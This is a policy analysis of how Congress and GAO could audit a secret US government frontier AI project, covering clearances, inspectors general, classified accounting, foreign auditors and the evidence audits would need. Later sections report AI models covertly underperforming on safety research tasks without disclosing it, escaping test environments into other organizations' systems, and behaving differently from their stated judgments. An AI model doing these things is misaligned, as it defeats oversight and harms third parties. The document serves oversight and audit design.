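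Supporters of clearing more congressional aides often cite a remark by George Tenet, a former CIA director, that 95 percent of leaks come from the executive branch. But about 1.2 million people in the executive branch and its contractors had Top Secret clearances in 2017, compared with perhaps one or two thousand in Congress. Congress could therefore leak far more per person even if it were the source of only a small part of the other 5 percent. But some of those leaks may come from members of Congress, who can see secrets without a clearance, and denying clearances to their aides would not stop that.

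GAO's record is better evidence. Walker testified that, to his knowledge, nobody at GAO had leaked classified information since its creation in 1921. A former GAO analyst later disputed this, according to FAS's *A Forgotten Spy* (2009), recalling a colleague in the 1970s and 1980s who turned out to be an agent of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. The analyst did not think anyone had proved espionage beyond a reasonable doubt, and GAO let the man retire quietly. One suspected spy in almost nine decades is still a good record, if Walker and the analyst knew of every case.

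The risk from each additional person also depends on what that person can access. A frontier AI model is a file that someone could copy, so a leak could give a rival the whole system rather than a description of it. An adviser who reads test results poses a much smaller risk than one who can download the model. POGO's *Senate Should Expand Capacity to Conduct Oversight Over Classified Programs* proposed that cleared staff get counterintelligence training similar to that of intelligence agency employees, and face the same punishment as those employees for mishandling secrets.

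Clearing more congressional aides for TS/SCI would cost little. POGO estimated in 2018 that investigating and approving one person cost about $5,000 and that the approval lasted five years. At that price, clearing one aide for each of the 435 representatives would cost about $2.2 million every five years, and less if many already had Top Secret clearances, because the investigation is the same. Training and secure rooms would add to the cost. The Congressional Budget Office found that a similar proposal for the Senate would have no effect on the budget.

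Other critics think Congress should get the executive branch to classify less, instead of clearing more people. That would help with records that should never have been secret, but it would do little to help Congress examine a frontier AI project, because even an open government would want to keep the model itself from its rivals.

The last objection to clearing more aides is that most have no need to know classified information. Supporters reply that a cleared aide would still have to show a need to know each time they sought access. But Congress and the executive branch disagree about who decides whether an aide has that need. Congressional rules leave it to the member's or committee's office, while the executive branch leaves it to the agency where the information originated. If the agency decides, it can turn away even a cleared aide, so hundreds of new clearances might not get any engineers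 into a secret AI project.

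## Who else audits secret spending, in the United States and abroad?

Inspectors general, the executive branch's own auditors, have broader access to intelligence than GAO has. But some agency heads can stop their inquiries on national security grounds, and the president can dismiss the inspectors general themselves. Several other countries let their national auditors examine intelligence spending, usually on condition that very few people see the results.

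### What inspectors general can see

Twelve inspectors general oversee the 18 agencies and parts of departments that make up the intelligence community. One of them, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, can examine any program the Director of National Intelligence is responsible for. Congress created that post in 2010.

This inspector general has a right of direct access to records and can question any employee or contractor. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, an agency may not refuse a record merely because it is highly classified or belongs to a separate compartment. Employees who refuse to cooperate can be fired, and contractors who refuse can lose their contracts. But the inspector general may not subpoena the intelligence agencies.

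In practice, access is slower than the law suggests. The *Semiannual Report* (2026) from the Intelligence Community's inspector general covers October 2025 to March 2026 and describes "substantive delays" in getting information from agencies and from other inspectors general. The inspector general's office has no technical means of searching most records held outside ODNI, so it has to ask for them. The people who retrieve the records may work for the official under investigation, which creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction."

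An inspector general who asked a secret AI project for its test results could have the same problem. The project's managers might hand over only the results they liked, and the inspector general would have trouble finding out whether there were others.

### Who can stop an inquiry?

The rules differ by agency:

| Inspector general | What the agency's head can do | What Congress hears |
|---|---|---|
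| CIA | Stop an inquiry to protect "vital national security interests" | The director's reasons, within 7 days |
| Intelligence community | The same | The DNI's reasons, within 7 days |
| Defense Department | Stop an inquiry that needs information on intelligence, sensitive operational plans or certain other secrets | A statement from the inspector general within 30 days, then the secretary's reasons within another 30 |
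| Energy Department | Deny access to intelligence and to secret nuclear information | A statement from the inspector general, within 30 days of learning the secretary's reasons |

It would be hard to block the CIA's inspector general without Congress finding out. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the inspector general may send the intelligence committees comments on the director's reasons for blocking an inquiry, and must tell them immediately if, after trying every alternative, the inspector general cannot get important documents for an inquiry.

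The secretary of defense has more discretion. Title 5 of the U.S. Code puts the department's inspector general under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control" in these sensitive inquiries, and Congress might wait 60 days for an explanation.

The U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy* lets the energy secretary withhold information from the department's inspector general but does not mention stopping a whole audit. That distinction may matter little in an audit of AI, because if a weapons laboratory trained a model on nuclear weapon designs, the secretary might be able to deny the inspector general access to the model itself.

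The attorney general has a similar power over the Justice Department's inspector general under the U.S. Code. Agency heads can classify their explanations to Congress, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often any of them has stopped an inquiry.

### How the findings reach Congress

The CIA's inspector general sends a classified report twice a year to the CIA director, who has 30 days to pass it to the intelligence committees and may add comments. The CIA director must also give either committee any individual audit that its chair or senior minority member requests. The intelligence community's inspector general reports in much the same way, through the director of national intelligence (DNI). Since February 2026, the DNI has also had to send those reports to the subcommittees that handle defense spending.

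An intelligence employee or contractor who wants to warn Congress about a serious problem can file an "urgent concern" with an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. If the inspector general finds it credible, the head of the agency has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.

The intelligence community's inspector general received seven complaints filed as urgent concerns in the six months to March 2026 and forwarded none. Three did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern, two came from people not entitled to use the procedure, one was withdrawn, and one was still open. The inspector general rejected one of the two ineligible people because their employer did not count as part of the intelligence community. An engineer on a secret AI project outside the intelligence agencies could be turned away for the same reason.

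### What the intelligence community's inspector general examines

The office finished five projects in those six months, most of them about administration. It checked whether ODNI classified documents correctly, reviewed how agencies shared information about cyber threats, and inspected the ODNI office that plans for emergencies. It also oversaw a financial audit of ODNI and reviewed another inspector general's audit work. The projects produced 30 recommendations, 21 of them from the financial audit.

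Some of the 12 projects still under way come closer to intelligence work. One examines how the FBI handles confidential informants, and several deal with insider threats, meaning employees or contractors who misuse their access. Another inspects the cybersecurity of certain national security systems. Insider threats and cybersecurity would also be useful subjects to audit in a secret AI project, where an insider might try to copy the model.

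The unclassified report describes no projects about AI. The office had earlier worked with Congress on how ODNI was adopting AI, and it says this work led to several provisions in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2026. It may also be doing more than it can say publicly, since it describes one current inspection only as covering "a sensitive IC program." Still, little in the public record suggests that the office has tested an advanced AI model.

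### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. They learned of it in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities." According to The Washington Times (2025), those dismissed included the inspectors general of Defense and Energy, two of the departments most likely to host a secret AI project.

A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. Trump gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general he dismissed sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" he had broken the law, CBS News reported. She declined to reinstate them because Trump could give the required notice and remove them again 30 days later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

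Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute about the president's power to remove agency heads. The Court has since ruled, and an appeals court is now considering what the ruling means for two other agencies, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026). In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare for the next stage of the case, which could still result in back pay for the inspectors general.

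The notice rule was meant to give Congress time to object. After the ruling, a president who removes an inspector general without notice has little reason to expect a court to order reinstatement.

Most of the posts then went more than eight months without a nominee, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*. Career officials filled in. *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* (Broadwater, 2026) reports that some of the eventual replacements have openly political backgrounds and have investigated alleged fraud in the states instead of in their own agencies. Broadwater's examples are about domestic politics, so they are weak evidence about how inspectors general now treat secret programs. But any inspector general who considers halting a president's favorite AI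 project now knows that the other 17 were fired.

### Can the public trust a secret agency's accounts?

ODNI must have a full financial audit every year. A private accounting firm conducts it, and the inspector general oversees the work. For fiscal 2025, the firm could not get enough evidence to give an opinion on ODNI's accounts.

Some of the resulting recommendations are very basic. The inspector general asked ODNI to identify all the software it owns for internal use and to keep documents that support its recorded value. An AI model is also software, so an agency that cannot list its software might have trouble telling an auditor how many copies of a model it has or what they cost.

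Even when accounts pass an audit, the public version may be deliberately inaccurate. In October 2018 the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board, which sets accounting rules for the US government, approved SFFAS 56, a standard that lets agencies change their public financial statements to protect classified activities. Agencies can leave out information or show spending under the wrong heading, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Accounting Board Okays Deceptive Budget Practices* (2018). They keep accurate accounts separately so that auditors with clearances can check them.

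FASAB's *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56* does not allow these changes to affect an agency's net results for the year or its net position, which is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. For example, an agency that spent $500 million running a secret AI model could report the money as spending on something else, as long as the totals stayed the same. The standard also lets the government move a whole organization from one agency's accounts to another's.

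The Defense Department's inspector general objected to the draft guidance, writing, "We believe that no accounting guidance should allow this type of accounting entry" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Financial Accounts May Be “Modified” to Shield Classified Programs*). The accounting firm Kearney & Company thought agencies should black out secret figures or classify the whole statement instead of publishing false figures.

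Blacking out figures is more honest, because readers can see that something is missing. But if only one line is blacked out, anyone can work out the figure by subtracting the others from the total. The board's solution protects secrets better, but readers can no longer be sure that any particular line is true. Congress therefore needs someone who can read the classified accounts, because it cannot rely on the public ones to find a secret AI project or learn what it costs.

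### The spy satellite agency's unspent billions

Accounts of classified spending are of little use if nobody adds them up. The US government did not acknowledge the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs its spy satellites, until 1992. By the mid-1990s, the office had accumulated billions of dollars that its own leaders did not know it had.

Congress paid for satellites years in advance. When a satellite was late, cost less than expected or was canceled, the office responsible kept the money. According to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Management of the National Reconnaissance Program*, each office had its own accounting system and hid its work from the others. The offices did not routinely report their balances to headquarters, so nobody knew the total.

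The money came to light because the Senate intelligence committee asked in 1994 about the agency's new headquarters in Virginia. The building was expected to cost about $350 million, and local officials had been told it was for the company Rockwell. Committee staff found that it was far larger than the agency needed. The agency had spread the building's cost across the general part of several annual budgets instead of listing it separately. Senator John Warner conceded that Congress had known about the building and had received budgets that included it, but nobody had presented the committee with the full cost.

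The committee's questions led to the discovery of the unspent money. After further complaints from both chambers in June 1995, CIA Director John Deutch ordered an inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Agency Reportedly Salted Away $1-Billion Fund* (1995). Some of the newspaper's sources said the total might be less than $1 billion, while others put it at about $1.7 billion. A fuller review raised the total to $3.7 billion. In a May 1996 House debate printed in the Congressional Record, the chairman of the House intelligence committee confirmed the $4 billion figure given by the agency's new financial manager.

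Congress sent in the inspectors general of the CIA and the Defense Department only after the discovery. Their joint inspection ran from October to December 1995, according to The Black Vault's *1996 Joint Inspection of the National Reconnaissance Office*. Congress also took back about $2 billion, including $820 million that went to peacekeeping in Bosnia.

Deutch's inquiry found nothing illegal, and the Senate committee's vice chairman said that no funds had been lost or misspent. Agencies that build satellites also need some money in reserve. But Congress could have spent the money beyond that reserve on something else, and it kept approving new money for an agency that already had plenty.

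An auditor who could see every office's books could have found the surplus by comparing the money Congress provided with what each office spent. The New York Times also blamed Congress, noting that few members understood the technical language of spy satellites and that some did not know what they were approving. A secret AI project that pays for chips and electricity years in advance could build up a similar surplus, especially if several agencies share the cost.

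### Auditors abroad

Britain, Germany, Australia and India have each settled differently how much of this work to give their national auditor.

| Country | Who examines secret spending? | Who gets the results? | What can be held back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | National Audit Office | The chair of a parliamentary committee sees the full accounts, and the public gets a summary | The identities of some sources and details of especially sensitive operations |
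| Germany | Federal Court of Audit | Two small parliamentary panels and the ministries concerned | Findings on secret budgets, from the public and most of parliament |
| Australia | Australian National Audit Office | Parliament and the public | Anything the attorney-general certifies would harm the public interest |
| India | An official chosen by the government | The national auditor gets a certificate | The records behind the certificate |

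Britain is the closest comparison to the United States because the head of its National Audit Office is an officer of the House of Commons. The office audits the accounts of the three main intelligence agencies every year. The National Audit Act 1983 also gives it a general right to examine whether departments spend money efficiently, though it may not question the merits of government policy.

In 2003 Britain's national auditor published a report on the new headquarters of GCHQ, which intercepts communications. The estimated cost of moving the agency's computers had at one point risen more than tenfold. The problem was much like the one with the American satellite agency's headquarters, but in Britain the national auditor could examine it and tell the public.

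Under section 10a of Germany's Federal Budget Code, a confidential panel of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, approves the intelligence services' secret budgets, and the Federal Court of Audit examines the spending. The court reports to that panel, to the panel that oversees intelligence, and to the responsible ministry and the finance ministry. The auditors can therefore examine secret programs without sending their findings to every interested member, but most members have to trust the few who see the findings.

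A government can give auditors access and still stop them from publishing some of what they find, as happened in Australia. Auditors there examined the army's purchase of 1,100 Hawkeis, light armored trucks made by Thales. In June 2018 the attorney-general issued a certificate that barred part of the report from publication, citing national security and Thales's commercial interests. The auditor-general then said he could not give a clear conclusion on the purchase.

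Under section 37 of the Auditor-General Act 1997, Australia's auditor-general could give the missing material to the prime minister and other ministers, but not to a parliamentary committee. GAO, by contrast, can still give Congress a classified version. The commercial argument could also hinder an audit of a secret AI model, because the company building it would have many trade secrets to protect, and an embarrassing test result could easily look like one.

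India's Comptroller and Auditor General has little access to secret service spending. An official chosen by the government reviews the spending and certifies that it was proper, and the Auditor General accepts the certificate. The United States handles the CIA's certified spending the same way, but India relies on certificates much more widely.

### Is it safe to let a national auditor in?

Britain and Germany have let their national auditors examine intelligence spending for decades. Either government would probably have ended this access after a serious leak, so its survival is fairly good evidence that a national auditor can do this work safely. It is weaker evidence that auditors could safely examine secret operations, because both countries mainly use them to check money and management, and Britain withholds some operational details from its auditors.

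Politics also makes access easier in both countries. The government normally has a majority in parliament, so ministers have less reason to fear that their opponents will use an audit against them. An American president often faces a Congress run by the other party. Neither country has a close equivalent of the American argument that the constitution's separation of powers lets the president keep secrets from the legislature's auditors.

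The private accountants who audit ODNI's books need access to classified records, so the United States already lets outsiders see some of its intelligence accounts. GAO's auditors answer to Congress instead of an inspector general, but that does not make them any more likely to leak.

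## What would auditors need to examine in a secret frontier AI project?

The US government has not acknowledged any secret project to build a frontier AI model. As of December 2026, it gets most of its frontier AI from private companies, and some of their models run on classified military networks. If it started a secret project, auditors would need eight kinds of evidence, from contracts to incident reports. GAO's published AI reviews show that the agency can examine the contracts, but give little sign that it could test the model.

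### What the government is doing with frontier AI

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that coordinates policy rather than a program to build AI. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the task force. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

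Trump did not say what powers his Super Intelligence Force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) says the Force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and recommend what the federal government should do. Its report would therefore come around the start of February 2027.

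The Force could still affect an audit. As DNI, Clayton sets the rules on what intelligence agencies give GAO, and he could change them. GAO might also have trouble learning which companies the Force consults, as it did when it sued unsuccessfully to learn whom Vice President Cheney's energy advisers had met.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects. The department announces these awards publicly, so Genesis as a whole is not secret. But its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists national security among the mission's aims, and some of that work could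 be classified.

It is well established that the Pentagon uses private companies' models on classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was replacing Anthropic's models on those networks with other companies' models. Anthropic had wanted its contract to rule out certain uses in mass surveillance of US citizens and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that the contract allow "all lawful purposes," and the two sides are now in court. The Pentagon has moved some of the work to models from OpenAI and xAI. It has also put a government version of xAI's Grok on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform.

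The government also tests models in secret. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that these agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." Their framework for working with companies is voluntary. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (August 2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc."

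It is much less clear whether intelligence agencies are training models on their own secrets. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a bill the House intelligence committee approved, has a section on "harmonizing policies" for using classified data to train or refine AI models. At least one agency had probably considered such training, or the committee would not have asked for this. But the section is only a proposal, and it does not show that anyone had trained a model this way.

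An audit might therefore concern a model the government trained itself or, more likely at present, a company's model that an agency has altered.

### Eight kinds of evidence

The table lists what auditors would need and who could interpret it. A model's "weights" are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| What to examine | Main evidence | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|
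| Money and contracts | Signed contracts, amendments, invoices, records of donated computing | Auditing, contract law |
| Computing use | Chip inventories, logs of every job, electricity readings | Running large computer clusters |
| Security of the weights | Access lists, copying logs, results of simulated break-ins | Computer security |
| Test results | Questions, complete answers, settings, discarded tests | Testing AI models |
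| Instructions and training goals | Standing instructions, training examples, scoring rules, earlier versions | Training AI models |
| Who may command the model | Account lists, approvals, records of overrides | Computer security, law |
| Actual and authorized uses | Usage logs, written authorizations, legal opinions | Law, knowledge of the agency's work |
| Incidents | Incident reports, automatic alerts, staff messages | Investigation, computer security |

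### Which contract is the real one?

Even the terms of a contract can be hard to establish. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing the Pentagon. The document expands a 2025 deal worth up to $200 million, and in it the Pentagon asks for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates." A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the expanded deal.

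OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the final contract omits it. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to the clause. But the government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

An auditor could probably settle this by getting the signed contract and every later change from both the Pentagon and OpenAI, then comparing the two sets. An auditor who relied on one side's files could easily mistake a draft for the signed contract.

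An auditor who searched only ordinary contracts for the word "AI" could miss some of the AI that agencies acquire. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that companies sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had not set any specific requirement for it. Agencies also used agreements outside the federal purchasing regulations.

Donated computing is even harder to trace. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson 2026) reports that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are contributing $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits to a Genesis consortium, about 15 times the $159 million in second-phase awards described in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham 2026). A secret project that received such credits could train a large model while spending very little public money,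 so its budget would be a poor guide to its size.

### An illustration: was there another training run?

Computing records could show whether a project trained a model it did not declare. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a project has 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations per second. In practice the chips average 40 percent of that speed, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so:

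100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The project's managers declare training runs that total 2.2 × 10^26 operations. That leaves about 0.9 × 10^26 operations, or 29 percent, unexplained.

The auditor should first check the declared figure. A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations needed for training is about six times the number of parameters (the numbers in the weights) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 37 trillion tokens of training data would need about 2.2 × 10^26 operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the auditor would count only the parameters used.

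The auditor would ask for a log of every job on the cluster, showing when it started, how long it ran, how many chips it used and who started it. The auditor should look more closely at large jobs that do not match a declared run. The auditor could also ask what files each job saved, because a training run normally saves copies of the model as it goes.

The missing 29 percent could easily have an innocent explanation. The staff may have used the chips to run finished models, test them, generate training data or try out ideas on small models. A run may have crashed and started again. The chips may also have done less computing than the auditor assumed. The whole gap would disappear if they averaged 28 percent of top speed instead of 40, or if they sat idle for 26 of the 90 days, perhaps because a delivery was late.

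Electricity readings would help to choose between these explanations, since busy chips use far more power than idle ones, but they would not show what the chips were working on. A manager could also mislabel a job in the log, so the auditor would need to compare several records kept by different people. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* reports that the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department are working toward sharing classified commercial cloud computing. A cloud company's billing records would be a useful check on an agency's logs, but on a shared system the auditor would also have to separate the project's jobs from everyone else's.

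The method works best for finding a large training run and would miss many smaller changes to a model. Suppose retraining the finished model to stop refusing orders took 1 percent of the computing used in the declared runs, or 2.2 × 10^24 operations. An error of just 0.3 percentage points in the auditor's figure for the chips' average speed would be enough to hide the retraining. To find it, the auditor would have to go through the individual jobs or examine the model.

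### Who has a copy of the weights?

The auditor would start with a list of every place where the model's weights are stored, including backups and copies for testing. If a company built the model, it may have its own copy, which someone could steal even if the government's copy were secure. A cloud company's system administrators might also be able to access the weights.

GAO could do part of this work by checking the list of people who need the weights against the list of accounts that can open them. It made a similar comparison at a secret program in 1986.

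Logs of copying are harder to trust, because a log with no suspicious entries may mean that nobody stole the weights or that the thief used a route nobody was monitoring. Simulated break-ins are better evidence, because specialists look for such routes. But if the specialists fail to break in, the system may be secure, or they may have lacked the time or skill of a foreign intelligence service. The auditor should also find out what the managers did not let the specialists try.

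### Why test results may not be enough

A project's managers could mislead auditors by reporting only the best test results, or results from an older version of the model. A simple precaution against the second is to compare digital fingerprints calculated from the weights files of the model tested and the model in use. If the fingerprints match, the weights are the same. Auditors would still have to check the instructions and other software around the model, because these can also change its behavior.

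Small tests can also miss rare failures. If a model passes all 1,000 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The results would be even weaker evidence if the tests did not resemble the model's real work.

AI models can also behave differently from what their answers or test scores suggest. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that telling Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that its target was a real person did not make it attack less often, though the model often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety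 research, compared with about 16 percent on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and did not disclose that its work was worse.

Auditors would therefore need to run their own tests, vary how they describe the same task, and compare the results with records of the model's real work. The government's classified tests could give them independent results for one dangerous ability, hacking, but they would need other evidence to judge whether a model would hack without permission.

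### What has the project taught the model to do?

A model's standing instructions are the easiest part to read. Developers typically put them at the start of every conversation, and they may cover what the model should refuse and whose orders take priority. But a model also learns from examples and from scoring rules that reward some answers over others. It could have written instructions to refuse illegal orders but have been rewarded in training for obeying every order.

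An auditor would want to trace training goals like the one in the disputed OpenAI clause. The Pentagon has a reasonable case for fewer refusals, since a model built for the public may decline to discuss explosives with a bomb disposal technician. But a refusal might also be the last check on an unlawful order. The auditor could give the original model and the military version the same lawful and unlawful requests and see which ones only the original refuses.

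The auditor would also need earlier versions of the instructions and training data, with the date of each change and the name of whoever approved it, since a manager could restore the approved instructions just before the audit. Training records might still not show everything the model learned, because a model can learn behavior that nobody intended. For example, it might learn to defer to one senior official because that official's approval earned high scores in training.

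### Who gives the orders, and for what?

A project's organization chart might show that only a few officials can direct the model, while its account list might show that dozens of engineers can change the model's instructions or turn off its safeguards. GAO asked similar questions about DOGE, and at six agencies it could not get enough information to answer them.

Account records can also mislead. Several people may share an account, or one approved user may pass on requests from others. Some AI systems can take hundreds of steps after a single command, so the auditor would need to know which steps a person approved.

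To judge whether the model was used properly, an auditor would need a clear statement of what officials were allowed to do with it. The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* called for identifying prohibited and "high-impact" uses. An auditor could check usage logs against such a list.

The phrase "all lawful purposes" makes this much harder. If a contract banned mass surveillance, the auditor could look for it, but if a contract allows every lawful purpose, the auditor would first have to work out whether each kind of surveillance was legal, perhaps with the help of a secret legal opinion. That is a vaguer standard to audit against, even if, as the Pentagon can reasonably argue, Congress rather than a company should set the limits on military power.

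Usage logs would also contain some of the government's most sensitive secrets, such as the names of surveillance targets. The agency might offer the auditors summaries of a random sample, as the FBI did in the 1970s. But the auditors could not rely on the summaries unless they could read at least some of the original logs.

Even complete logs would show only what happened inside the system. If the model drafted a list of targets, auditors would need other records to find out whether anyone checked the list before acting on it.

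### What do a small number of incidents mean?

A project with few recorded incidents may be safe, or it may be failing to detect them. Companies have had trouble keeping models inside test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and then entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

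These companies told the public about their incidents, but managers of a secret project could lawfully keep a similar incident classified, and they might describe it as a software fault. The auditor should therefore start with the automatic alerts and check what the staff did about each one. Interviews with engineers would also help, because some problems may never have triggered an alert.

The Super Intelligence Force may recommend common rules. Wasinger and Yang mention reports that its work will cover AI incident reporting. Common definitions would let auditors compare projects, but the Force has not published any yet.

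### How GAO audits AI now

GAO published its main guide to auditing AI, the *AI Accountability Framework*, in June 2021. It suggests questions to ask about governance, data, performance and monitoring, and ways to check the answers. Much of this is still sensible, since an auditor of a secret project would certainly want to know who is responsible for the model and whether anyone monitors it after release. But the guide offers little help with a model that might behave differently during a test than in normal use. GAO wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

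GAO's April 2026 review of AI purchases is better evidence of what its auditors can do. They examined 13 purchases at four agencies and 44 related contracts and agreements. Unlike most agencies, the Defense Department does not have to publish a list of its AI projects, but its officials let GAO review a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. The auditors chose four of them to study more closely.

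That is encouraging, because the auditors could choose which secret work to examine instead of accepting whatever the Pentagon offered. But GAO could choose only from the list, and the managers of a closely held project might leave it off, much as the military once left its most sensitive sites off a list of critical assets.

GAO's auditors mostly read contracts and program documents and interviewed officials. They found that the four agencies were not systematically recording what they had learned from buying AI, including lessons about contract terms for testing. All four agreed to fix this. The finding is useful for management, but Congress cannot learn from it whether any particular model was safe.

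The review was also slow for such a fast-moving subject, taking 18 months. GAO cites a Stanford University estimate that the computing used to train notable models doubles about every five months. At that rate, it would have grown about 12-fold during the audit. The newest contract in the sample dated from February 2025, before the Pentagon's deals with the leading AI companies that summer. GAO looked at the most publicized AI purchasing efforts of fiscal 2025 in less depth.

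GAO's November 2026 technology assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity*, found that AI tools for defending computers are difficult to test and that defenders lack data and guidance on how to use them. One option it gave policymakers was to expand the environments for testing AI. GAO would need such an environment, approved for classified work, to examine a secret model.

### Proposals for auditing AI companies

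Recent proposals for auditing AI companies go further than GAO's own methods. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed that companies should have an independent outside auditor check whether their controls on frontier models work. The accord also calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, and a board committee that hears from everyone involved.

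The accord is two pages long and, as Mascellino notes, creates no new regulatory requirements. An outside auditor's report on a company's model could save GAO a lot of work. But the report might no longer describe the model's behavior if an agency later retrained it for secret use.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors learn too little if they can only question a model and read its answers. With access to the weights, they could study the model's inner workings or retrain a copy to see whether it has hidden abilities. They would also need documents about how the developer trained and tested the model.

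*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes a narrower review, in which outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety rules. It describes minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which would draw on different amounts of information. This kind of review would suit GAO's auditors, but a project could follow all its rules and still be dangerous if the rules were poor.

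*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, all based on secure access to information that companies do not publish. An audit at the lowest level examines a system for a limited time. The highest level involves continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.

More access also makes a leak of the weights more likely. Auditors could reduce this risk by working on the project's computers, in its building, and taking away only their notes and test results after a security review. Because the project's staff would control the computers, the auditors would have to check the model's fingerprint and choose their tests without telling the staff in advance.

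GAO's access to secret programs fits the lower levels much better than the highest, because the Pentagon admits GAO auditors for one review at a time, and a frontier AI project could retrain its model soon after they left.

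## Could Congress build the audit and expert support such a project needs?

Congress could probably build this support, but it would work better at some agencies than at others. GAO already has the legal authority to examine a secret AI project at the Energy Department, and it has a fair chance of getting access to one at the Defense Department. At an intelligence agency, it would need a new law or a Director of National Intelligence (DNI) willing to grant more access. In all three cases, GAO would also need AI specialists with security clearances, and it probably has very few.

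### The same request in three places

Suppose a Senate committee with jurisdiction over the project asks GAO for the complete results of the model's safety tests and a list of everyone who can copy its weights.

GAO would have the best chance if a nuclear weapons laboratory had trained the model as scientific research. The Department of Energy's *Audit Coordination, Resolution, and Follow-Up* (2020), an order last amended in January 2025, directs the department's offices to give GAO documents and access to staff and contractors, as far as the law allows. The order doesn't bind the company that runs the laboratory, but the company's contract requires it to cooperate with GAO.

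Department lawyers would review trade secrets, drafts and messages to or from the White House before GAO received them. If an AI company had helped build the model, the lawyers might have to review most of the test results, which could take a long time. If the department then withheld the results, GAO could sue unless a legal exception applied.

GAO's chances of auditing the project would be much worse if the department's intelligence office ran it, even in the same building, because that office follows the DNI's rules. The intelligence community's inspector general could still audit it.

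The auditors would also depend on the department's own records. In an April 2025 letter to GAO, lawmakers worried that a new order on the national laboratories scaled back controls on procurement and contracting (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025). If the department checks less of its own work, auditors will have fewer records to examine.

If the project were in a Defense Department special access program, GAO would first have to get its staff admitted, and officials could refuse. Once admitted, the auditors could ask for both the test results and the access list. Congress might also have a little time to plan an audit, because *DoDI 5205.11* (2024) bars the Pentagon from creating a new top-level special access program until 30 days after it notifies the defense committees in writing. But the Pentagon prefers to add new secrets to existing programs, in which case it would still notify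 the committees but would not have to wait.

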